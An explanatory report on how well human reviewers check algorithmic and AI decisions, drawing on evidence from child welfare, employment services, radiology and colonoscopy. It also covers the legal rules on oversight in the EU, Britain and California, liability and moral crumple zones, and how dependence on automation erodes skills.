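A score can also have little effect on decisions. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studied a county in the western United States whose computer system could display the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Across about 130,000 observations, morning teams investigated slightly fewer low-risk reports, and this effect faded over time.

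*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines transcripts of meetings about 207 referrals in Douglas County, Colorado, where a random subset of teams could see a risk score. These teams had to discuss the case and reach a view before they looked at the score. They accepted scores that agreed with their view without question, dismissed mid-range scores as uninformative, and usually explained away scores that contradicted them.

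Some of the workers' explanations were sound. The score omitted the current allegation, and a team might know that the family was already seeing a social worker. Others were guesses about a model the workers didn't understand. Several assumed that a parent's criminal record had raised the score, although the tool didn't use criminal records. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision, both towards closer attention to the child.

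The Douglas County teams resemble those in the trial by Grimon and Mills, and the tools came from the same research centre. The Douglas teams saw the score after forming a view, while the trial teams saw it before they deliberated. This may explain why the Douglas teams mostly defended their first opinion and the trial teams used the score. The counties, the versions of the tool and the training also differed, so the comparison can't establish that the order was the cause.

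### When overrides make decisions worse

Reviewers who disagree with a machine are not necessarily catching its errors. Sweden's public employment service uses an algorithm to recommend which jobseekers should look for work on their own and which should join a support programme. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) examined 130,705 of these decisions by 892 caseworkers, who could also draw on a conversation with the jobseeker.

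Researchers cannot observe how a person sent to a programme would have fared without it. Rambjer got around this by using the booking system, which assigned jobseekers to caseworkers more or less at random. Caseworkers therefore had similar clients, but some sent far more of them to programmes than others did. She compared strict and lenient caseworkers to estimate how people would have fared if the service had followed the algorithm exactly.

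The share of people left to search alone who find work indicates how well a caseworker can tell who needs no help. On this measure, caseworkers did 1.3 percentage points worse than the algorithm, and only 20% of them beat it. Caseworkers who deviated more from the algorithm also had lower employment among their clients overall. But the algorithm was weak. By the agency's own figures, it classified 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 57% for random classification.

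Poor judgement explains only part of this. Caseworkers predicted better than chance when they recorded good job prospects as their reason for overruling the algorithm. They also seem to have had other aims. The algorithm recommended programmes to immigrants more often than their job prospects warranted, and caseworkers partly offset this by sending more Swedish-born people to programmes. But employment then fell among those Swedish-born people and did not improve among immigrants. Such overrides are mistakes if the goal is total employment, though someone who cares about equal treatment may count them as corrections.

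Doctors can also be bad at combining their own judgement with a machine's. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, though more context about the patient did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of their own readings.

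The second mistake matters because both opinions may come from the same evidence. Suppose a patient is as likely as not to have a disease before a scan, and a radiologist thinks a shadow on the scan raises the odds to 4 to 1. The AI reports the same odds. If the two opinions were based on independent evidence, the combined odds would be 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%. If both are based on the same shadow, the odds are still 4 to 1, or 80%. Agreement with a machine can therefore make a reviewer much too confident.

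### What an override rate can't tell us

From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer program to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the category, but the digital-rights group Panoptykon reported that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. That rate alone doesn't establish that the clerks were approving the program's output without checking it, but they may have been, since they reportedly had too little time and feared their supervisors.

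Imagine three offices that each handle 1,000 cases and override the software in ten of them. The figures are invented.

| | Software's errors | Errors caught | Correct decisions overturned | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Office A** | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Office B** | 100 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| **Office C** | 100 | 1 | 9 | 108 |

All three offices have an override rate of 1%, but review in office A is perfect, review in office B misses nine errors in ten, and office C would do better without reviewers. In the notation of the review formula, the override rate is *ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*, so we can't work out *e*, *d* or *f* from the override rate alone.

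A falling override rate is just as ambiguous, because the software may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped reading. The Swedish results suggest that a high rate isn't reassuring either. Overrides can also be hard to count. The Swedish service recorded 3,161 reasons for deviating, but it required a reason only when a caseworker departed from one kind of recommendation, so dividing that number by all decisions would give a misleadingly low rate.

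To find out whether review works, an organisation needs an independent source of the right answer. It can ask a second expert to decide a random sample of cases without seeing the software's output, or track what happened to the people affected. Tracking outcomes is hard in cases like lending, where a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

### What good review depends on

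The reviewers in the Colorado trial knew what information they had that the machine lacked. At the end, supervisors could correctly explain that the score summarised only a family's history. But extra information isn't enough. Swedish caseworkers spoke to each jobseeker and still did worse than the algorithm, perhaps because a short conversation reveals little about who will find work. The Greek teachers had a complete list of right and wrong answers and still left much of the error uncorrected.

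Time matters too, though no study here varied it directly. The Douglas County teams spent about 12 minutes on each referral, and in the trial by Grimon and Mills the benefit was larger in cases that teams discussed for at least 15 minutes. Those cases were also harder, so the extra time may not have caused the larger benefit. Still, a person who faces hundreds of prompts in a session can't give each one that much time.

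The evidence for group discussion is mixed. One member may know something that the others don't, and Grimon and Mills saw signs that larger teams reduced disparities between families more than smaller ones did. But they did not assign team size at random, and they couldn't show that larger teams protected children better. In Douglas County, team members often helped one another find reasons to dismiss the score.

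Reviewers' approval is meaningful only if they are free to disagree with the tool. The Colorado workers faced no professional penalty for ignoring it, while in Sweden some deviations needed a committee's approval. Yet most Swedish caseworkers made worse choices when they used the discretion they had, so the freedom to disagree helps only where reviewers can improve on the tool's decisions.

Reviewers could learn from feedback whether they catch machine errors, but few get any. A Swedish jobseeker sees whichever caseworker is free at each meeting, or moves to a local office, so the caseworker who overruled the algorithm may never hear how the case turned out. Child-protection teams also learn little about a family they decline to visit unless someone reports it again. The Colorado teams did well without much feedback, so reviewers may not need it to perform well, but without it they can't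 find out how well they perform.

### Proposed remedies

Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty ways to support people who oversee agents. Most come from research on other kinds of work, and a few are their own untested proposals.

**Judging first** means that reviewers record their own view before they see the machine's, which should prevent anchoring. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, designs that made people think before relying on an AI's advice reduced overreliance, although participants liked them less. The drawback appeared in Douglas County, where teams that had already reached a decision found reasons to keep it. Judging first suits cases where the main danger is that reviewers will copy the machine, but it may backfire where they already trust themselves too much. An organisation could reduce that risk by sending disagreements to a second person who made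 neither judgement. Judging first also requires the reviewer to do the whole task, which removes most of the savings from automation.

Planting errors among the cases a reviewer checks is the most direct way to measure how many she catches. Airports use a version of this, in which software inserts images of weapons into luggage scans. If a machine errs in 1% of cases, a reviewer must check about 3,000 cases to encounter 30 real errors, and someone has to know which cases those were. A manager can plant 30 errors within days. If the reviewer catches 27 of them, her true catch rate is probably between about 73% and 98%. Planting also makes errors more frequent, which may keep reviewers alert. But the result is reliable only if the planted errors resemble real ones, because a reviewer who catches obvious fakes may still miss the subtle mistakes that a capable system makes. Managers must also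 ensure that no planted error takes effect.

**Rotation and breaks** address fatigue, even if the reviewer doesn't notice her attention slipping. They don't help a reviewer who lacks expertise or information. Rotation may even hurt when an agent has been working for hours, because the new supervisor hasn't followed the plan and must rely on the agent's summary. Moving people between assisted and unassisted work is also meant to preserve the skills they would need without the machine.

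When AI agents ask people to approve their actions, sending fewer and clearer requests may help more than asking people to concentrate harder. Developers can block dangerous actions, let harmless ones through and group related changes into a single review. They can also make each prompt explain what the action will do to the user's files and whether it can be undone, rather than show only a command. The risk is that whoever decides in advance which actions are harmless may get it wrong.

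Training is a common recommendation, but a general warning that AI makes mistakes probably won't help much. Megalokonomou, who worked on the marking experiment, said in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people need to see how and when their judgement is likely to go wrong. Her team is developing a course for teachers based on this idea.

Managers could also monitor reviewers, for instance by checking whether they spend less time on each case while approving just as many. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that people may change their behaviour to suit the measure. For example, a reviewer who is timed can leave a file open without reading it.

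Sometimes the best remedy is to stop asking people to review everything. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's predictions with their own readings properly, each case should usually go to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. No human would check the scans sent to the AI, so a hospital would need to know beforehand which scans the AI reads well. It would also have to keep testing a sample of them, because no radiologist would otherwise notice if the AI stopped reading them well.

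## What the law requires of human oversight

Human reviewers don't reliably catch a machine's errors, but many laws require organisations to involve a person. Some laws forbid certain decisions unless a person takes part. Others let software decide but require that a person be able to oversee it, or give the people affected a right to an explanation and an appeal. Many laws combine these approaches.

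The ban on solely automated decisions is the oldest of these rules. In 1978 France barred its courts from basing decisions that assess a person's behaviour solely on automated processing (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). A European directive extended the idea beyond the courts in 1995, and the ban is now in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

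### Decisions that need a person

Article 22 of the GDPR applies when software makes a decision about someone without human involvement and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing a welfare benefit or an online credit application qualifies, while most online advertising doesn't.

The ban has wide exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person has the right to have a human step in, to give their side and to contest the result. In practice, a bank can often let software refuse loans as long as someone will reconsider a refusal if the applicant asks.

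A bank can also avoid Article 22 by having a person make the final decision. Under European regulators' 2017 guidelines, a token review doesn't count, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. But token reviews are hard to identify, because a credit officer who accepts 99 of every 100 recommendations may be reading them carefully or not at all. A regulator would have to investigate how she works.

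This difficulty didn't arise in the largest Article 22 case so far, because Dutch regulators found that no human had taken part in the decisions. They fined Uber €824.99 million in August 2026. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low. *Automated decisions* (2026), published by the French regulator CNIL, which worked on the case, describes a "complete absence of human intervention".

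Uber has since stopped the practice but has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company called the fine disproportionate and said its policies include human reviews. A fine this large may well deter other companies, but it did little at the time for the drivers, who first complained in 2020 about events going back to 2018.

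### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, sells banks a score that estimates how likely a person is to repay. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. The company gave her the score and a general outline of its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

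On December 7, 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a credit score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. The judges also saw that the law would have a gap if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, because the applicant could then demand an explanation only from the bank, which didn't know how the score worked.

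In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the bank had formal authority and SCHUFA had much of the real authority. The judgment attaches legal duties to real authority, which makes it harder for an organisation to avoid Article 22 by having someone else formally make the decision. The same reasoning could apply to a company that ranks job applicants for employers, though the Court ruled only on credit scores.

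The Court didn't define how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the score itself to count as a decision. A credit bureau's duties therefore depend on how lenders use its scores, which the bureau may be unable to observe. If one bank refuses everyone below a cutoff and another weighs the score against income and savings, the same score could count as a decision at the first bank but not at the second.

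In February 2025 the Court clarified what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complicated formula would not. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must submit it to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

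### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The current text gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions, and regulators read this as a prohibition. The Commission's version would state that such decisions are allowed under certain conditions. The digital-rights group EDRi (2026) objected that this abandons a prohibition with limited exceptions.

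National governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, scaled back that change. A compromise described in the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) kept the prohibition but loosened the exception for contracts. The June draft mandate, in the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), explains that a company could use this exception to automate a decision even if a human could have made it.

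How strictly "necessary" is read may matter more than whether Article 22 is called a right or a prohibition. On a strict reading, automation is hardly ever necessary for a loan contract, because a human can make almost any lending decision. A looser reading would let lenders automate as they choose, although applicants could still demand human intervention.

EU governments agreed their final negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on October 21, 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that negotiations could begin only once the European Parliament had settled its own position. The existing Article 22 therefore still applies in December 2026.

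### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 relies more on oversight than on bans. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit, education and policing, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in products such as machinery. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to:

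- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt the system safely.

The organisation that uses the system (the deployer) must assign oversight to people with enough competence, training, authority and support. Two people must usually confirm a face-recognition match separately before anyone acts on it, though the law can waive this for police and border authorities.

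These requirements concern what overseers are able to do. Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each decision or set a share of errors that reviewers must catch. A bank could give its staff training, a clear display and the power to override, and they might still accept every score. Regulators could argue that such oversight isn't effective, but the Act sets no numerical standard for judging it.

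These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them. The new date for stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring, is December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. Makers of products with built-in high-risk AI have until August 2, 2028, according to Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's association. Systems already on the market by those dates will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly, but those that public authorities use have a separate deadline.

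The AI Act also gives people the right to have a deployer explain what part a high-risk system played in a decision that seriously affects them. Unlike Article 22, this right applies even when a person made the final decision, so it would cover the loan applicant whose credit officer agreed with the score. The right will probably have little effect until the high-risk rules apply.

### Looser rules in Britain, and California's choice

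Britain inherited Article 22 when it left the EU but replaced it on February 5, 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now automate significant decisions for any lawful purpose, but strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. A decision counts as automated under the Act if it had no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations on what that means.

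The change matters less than it seems for ordinary loans, because EU lenders can already use the contract and consent exceptions if they offer similar safeguards. It matters more where no exception applies. British law would not forbid Uber's automatic suspensions as such, if Uber told drivers about them and drivers could get a person to reconsider. Drivers would still have to request the review themselves, and they would lose income while they waited.

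California has adopted rules for businesses that use software to replace, or substantially replace, human decisions about loans, housing, education, jobs or health care. From January 1, 2027, these businesses will have to notify people in advance and explain the software's role on request. They must also let people opt out, with some exceptions. For example, a business doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

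The rules don't apply if a business involves a human who knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. This test is clearer than "meaningful" involvement, but it doesn't require the reviewer to improve the decisions. Since the 1970s, US federal law has given credit applicants a simpler protection, the right to the specific reasons for a refusal, whether a person or a machine made the decision.

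### Green's case against oversight duties

In 2022 the policy scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies do harm because the promise of oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed or controversial system. If the system then fails, the agency and its supplier can blame the person assigned to oversee it.

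Some evidence supports this legitimising effect. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* cites a growing number of studies in which people felt more comfortable with AI when a human was involved, but notes that there is limited evidence that the human improves the results. It gives the hypothetical example of two hospitals that use the same diagnostic tool, where only one has doctors check the output. Patients might well prefer that hospital, even if its treatment were no better.

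In-Mind also asks how a doctor who is right 80% of the time could correct a tool that is right 90% of the time. Suppose there are only two possible diagnoses and the errors are independent. The doctor and the tool disagree in 26% of cases, and the tool is right in about 69% of those. If the doctor always overrules the tool, accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. She helps only if she can tell when the tool is wrong, and legal authority to override it doesn't give her that ability.

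Green proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public would then review the case through a democratic process before the agency could go ahead. This would shift the burden of proof to the agency, whereas oversight duties typically assume that involving a person will help.

The randomised trial in Colorado's child-protection service shows that agencies can sometimes produce such evidence. But the law there ruled out testing the algorithm without human reviewers, so a strict ban on removing reviewers can make it harder to learn what they add. Green's proposal could also delay a useful system while an agency collected proof, even though few agencies have had to prove that their unaided staff decide well. It would be fairer to compare the new arrangement with the current one, and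 to allow small trials before full approval.

### An appeal and someone to answer it

The best reply to Green is that requiring a human serves purposes besides accuracy. It gives the affected person someone to appeal to and makes someone answerable for the result. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, criticises research on oversight for usually centring on the official who uses the system. Ji thinks it matters at least as much whether the affected person can understand and question the decision.

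Appeals also direct scarce human attention to the refusals that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that software refuses 1,000 applicants and 100 of the refusals are wrong. If half of the wrongly refused people appeal and a tenth of the others do, the reviewer gets 140 cases, of which 50 are errors. That's about 36%, compared with 10% among all refusals. Applicants may also bring information that the software never had. But relying on appeals leaves the 50 wrongly refused people who don't appeal without help.

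This reply is a stronger argument for a right of appeal than for a duty to have someone sign off on every case. A reviewer who approves hundreds of files a day may never hear from the people in them. It also holds only if the person who hears the appeal can act on it. In-Mind warns that patients may trust a doctor to explain or change a machine's diagnosis when she can do neither. Green's demand for evidence makes sense for appeals too. An agency could report how many people appeal, how long they wait and how often they win.

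### The moral crumple zone

Making someone answerable can be unfair to that person. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the "moral crumple zone", in which a human with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

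A 2018 crash in Arizona partly fits this description. An Uber test car was driving itself when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier but failed to identify her correctly. Uber kept the car's factory-fitted emergency braking off whenever the computer was driving, and had earlier cut the staff in each test car from two to one.

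Prosecutors decided that Uber wasn't criminally liable, but they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. They also faulted Uber for doing too little to counter the inattention that sets in when people supervise automation, and Vasquez had no control over what Uber did.

Laws can prevent some of this by assigning blame to whoever has control. Once Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is fully in force, the person in the driver's seat of an approved self-driving car will generally be immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. The company behind the system will be responsible instead. The person must still take over when the car signals a handover, so the fairness of the arrangement will depend on how much warning they get.

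### How liability changes delegation

If the law reduces an organisation's liability whenever a person signs, the organisation has a reason to pay for signatures instead of careful review. Suppose the bank from the first example of the review formula could also pay someone 1 per case to sign without reading. The other figures stay the same, including the 5% error rate and the loss of 1,000 per error. The table shows the bank's expected cost per case under two invented liability rules.

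| | Bank always bears the full loss | A signature cuts the bank's share to 40% |
|---|---|---|
| **No reviewer** | 50 | 50 |
| **Signature without reading** | 51 | 21 |
| **Careful review** | 39.5 | 21.8 |

Careful review is the cheapest option for the bank when it always bears the full loss. But if a reviewer's signature limits the bank's liability, it is slightly cheaper for the bank to have the reviewer sign without reading, which makes the reviewer a moral crumple zone. The total cost to everyone then rises from 39.5 to 51 per case, which is worse than having no reviewer.

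Liability can also discourage delegation too much. Suppose the bank's clerks err in 8% of cases, but courts make the bank pay only half of the loss from a clerk's mistake. Clerks' errors then cost the bank an average of 40 per case, while the unreviewed software's errors cost it 50, so the bank may keep the clerks even though they make more mistakes. To avoid pushing organisations towards the worse decision-maker, the law would have to hold them equally liable for the same harm, whether a person or software caused it.

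Courts have begun to settle who is liable when software causes harm. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds. It rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The same year, a US judge allowed a job applicant to pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, which supplies screening software, on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. If suppliers share liability, they will have more reason to test their products, though employers may check them less.

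EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to adopt a directive that treats software as a product, so that victims of a defective AI system can claim compensation without proving that its maker was careless. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. It will therefore encourage more caution with medical software than with credit scores. In 2022 the Commission proposed a law to make it easier to sue over harm from AI in other cases, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Someone wrongly refused a loan by software may still seek compensation under the GDPR, but would have to show that the lender or the credit bureau broke the rules and that this caused the loss.

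## How dependence makes delegation hard to reverse

A legal right to human review does little good if nobody left in the organisation can do the work. Institutional dependence means that an organisation can no longer do a task acceptably without an automated system. Organisations become dependent when their staff lose skills, when they stop hiring and training people for the work, when they rebuild procedures and records around the software, or when they rely on a supplier they can't easily replace. These changes often happen together, but each takes separate work to undo.

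### Bainbridge's irony

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how operators lose their skills when industrial plants are automated. Engineers automate the routine work and leave a person to take over when something goes wrong. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots back and forth. Skills decay without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may control it like a novice. The operator also has to take over when the plant is behaving abnormally, which demands more skill than usual.

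The problem may stay hidden for years. Bainbridge noted that former manual operators ran the automated plants of her day, and that later generations would lack their manual skills. She also saw that the most reliable systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would rarely have to step in. Her paper is mostly argument, with few measurements. A review three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

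### A simple model of practice

An illustrative model shows how skill could depend on practice. Let skill *S* run from 0 to 1. A person practises on a share *p* of cases and software handles the rest. In each period, practice adds *gp*(1 − *S*) to her skill, because a less skilled person has more to learn, and disuse removes *k*(1 − *p*)*S*. Her skill settles where the gain equals the loss:

*S* = *gp* / (*gp* + *k*(1 − *p*)).

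If the learning rate *g* is 0.3 and the forgetting rate *k* is 0.1, her skill settles at 0.75 when she practises on half of the cases and at 0.25 when she practises on a tenth. If she cuts her practice from a half to a tenth, her skill is still about 0.5 after five periods, so an early test would make the change look safer than it is. If she then did every case herself, her skill would return to 0.75 in about two periods.

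The forgetting rate, *k*, matters as much as the amount of practice. If *k* were 0.01, practising on a tenth of cases would keep skill at about 0.77. The same practice schedule could therefore be enough to maintain a skill that people forget slowly but not one they forget quickly.

Fading skill can also make further delegation look sensible. In the review formula, the bank's loan reviewer caught 60% of the software's errors, and her reviews were worth 20.5 per case, about twice their cost of 10. If she caught only 30%, they would be worth 5.5, and the bank would save money by dropping her, but then nobody would be practising the skill.

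### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The best-known recent evidence of skill loss comes from a study of four Polish centres that Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI tool for detecting adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 procedures before the change and 22.4% of the 648 afterwards. The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

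According to The Hospitalist, once the centres had the AI tool, they randomly assigned procedures to be done with or without it. This makes it less likely that doctors reserved unassisted procedures for patients with fewer adenomas. But the comparison between the two periods was not randomised, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

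*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no such loss. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures, performed before, during and after their use of an AI tool. The researchers counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, and the table shows the results.

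| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Less experienced doctors** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| **Experienced doctors** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate changed by a statistically significant amount. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same. But the trial was too small to rule out a substantial loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden some loss, and some of them did very few procedures in the last phase.

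The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary, citing an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was on. If the Polish doctors carried that habit into their unassisted work, they could have missed more without forgetting anything, and the habit could fade after they stopped using AI. The experienced Norwegians also got no measurable benefit from the AI, perhaps because they hardly relied on it and so had little to lose when they stopped.

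### Which skills fade

Pilots seem to retain the hand-eye skills of manual flight better than the mental ones. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, a team led by Stephen Casner of NASA had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft, even if they said they rarely practised. They did worse at mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display (Werfelman 2015). In the model's terms, *k* seems to be low for aircraft control and high for navigation. The study graded each pilot on one occasion, so it couldn't measure how fast anyone's skills had declined.

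Office work relies mainly on this second, mental kind of skill. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied a firm that had automated its accounting for fixed assets such as buildings and equipment. Staff gradually paid less attention to what the software was doing, to its output and to their own competence, and neither they nor their managers necessarily noticed that skills were being lost. Management then discontinued the software. One of the researchers reported in RealKM (2024) that the accountants could not do the task without it and had to relearn how.

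The firm recovered. If the staff are still there, returning to human decisions requires a period of retraining, during which work is slower and worse. A single firm can't show how common such losses are, but it does show that good results from the software are no evidence that staff could manage without it.

### Skills that people never acquire

A person who learns a job with AI from the start may never develop the skill that her older colleagues are losing. In the model, the skill of a newcomer who practises on a tenth of cases rises from 0 towards 0.25 and never passes it, while a veteran's skill declines towards the same level. But people usually relearn something faster than they first learned it, so the veteran would probably regain the lost skill sooner than the newcomer could learn it.

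*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) surveys several experiments on how AI affects learning. In one, Shen and Tamkin gave professional software engineers an unfamiliar code library to learn. Those with AI help scored 17% lower on a later quiz and did not finish the work significantly faster. In a study of 211 participants, by contrast, Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted a week.

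How people used the AI may explain the difference. Engineers who asked it questions and engaged with the answers seemed to learn, while those who handed it the work did not. Contractor and Reyes saw the largest gains among people who asked for explanations, while those who had the AI write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had it. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who learned more may have been better learners to begin with. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. This study has the same weakness, because weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask for help.

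*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Among most users, stronger signs of AI use in their practice records were associated with slower growth in skill. This association was absent among users who also appeared on the rosters of elite contests that forbid AI. One possible explanation is that these contests select people who use AI to practise more rather than to avoid practising. These are correlations in an unusual group, but they suggest that exams without AI can distinguish between people whose AI-assisted work looks the same.

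### Training for work that may disappear

If people expect software to take over a kind of work, they may stop training for it before the software can do it. This is called anticipatory disinvestment. Suppose a qualification costs a student 150,000, including lost wages, and raises her pay by 10,000 a year for 30 years. Ignoring interest, she earns an extra 300,000, so she is better off enrolling. If she expects software to take over the work ten years after she qualifies, she expects to earn only an extra 100,000, which is less than the qualification costs.

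Her forecast may have consequences even if it is wrong. If enough students reason as she does, employers will run short of qualified people and have more reason to buy the software. Fewer people will also be able to take the work back.

Employers have a similar reason to cut junior posts. Trainees typically cost more than they produce at first, and they may leave for a rival once they are useful. Firms have hired them anyway, partly because somebody had to write first drafts and check routine files. When software does that work, firms lose their immediate reason to hire trainees. They may still need experienced reviewers in ten years, but each firm would prefer that its competitors train them.

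In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Demand for radiologists kept growing, and many countries are short of them today. The shortage would be worse if medical schools had taken his advice, but the episode isn't evidence that people invested less in training because of the forecast. Such evidence is hard to get because researchers would have to separate the effect of students' expectations about AI from all the other reasons a profession loses its appeal.

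Lost training takes longer to reverse than faded skill. If a profession takes ten years to learn and stops admitting students for five, it will have five missing year groups, and higher salaries can't shorten the time needed to train replacements. Recovery takes even longer if the teachers retire. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars for about a decade and brought it back in 2015, when officers worried about attacks on satellite navigation. Merchant officers had kept learning the method, so teachers and textbooks still existed. A skill that every institution dropped at once would be much harder to revive.

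### Procedures built around the software

An organisation can keep its experts and still be unable to work without the system. Suppose ten clerks each decided 20 loan applications a day, and the bank now uses software to decide 2,000. Even if all ten clerks stayed and kept their skills, they could handle only a tenth of the applications. To return to human decisions, the bank would have to hire 90 more clerks, turn customers away or make them wait. If the software works from data that was never prepared for loan officers, the bank might also have to recreate files they can read.

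When a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, people could take back some kinds of work at short notice but not others. The company withdrew the update within 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. Some British doctors' surgeries lost their appointment and records system and went back to paper notes and handwritten prescriptions. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, largely because its crew-tracking software could not keep up with the backlog of changes.

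Work that consists of separate cases is easier to take back from automated systems than work in which every decision depends on many others. A doctor can write one patient's prescription without knowing about any other patient's. An airline, however, has to match thousands of crew members to aircraft, and each change affects the next. Delta had its pilots and planes, but people could not redo that matching by hand quickly enough.

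The failure involved ordinary software, and most organisations restored their systems within days. It tested whether people could keep a service going briefly. There is little evidence on how good their decisions were in the meantime.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

Customers who depend on one supplier can lose access suddenly, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026 with its two most advanced models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. On June 12 the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), also from Anthropic, explains that the company switched both models off for everyone because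 it could not check users' nationality in real time. Some US organisations got Mythos 5 back after the government approved this on June 26, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

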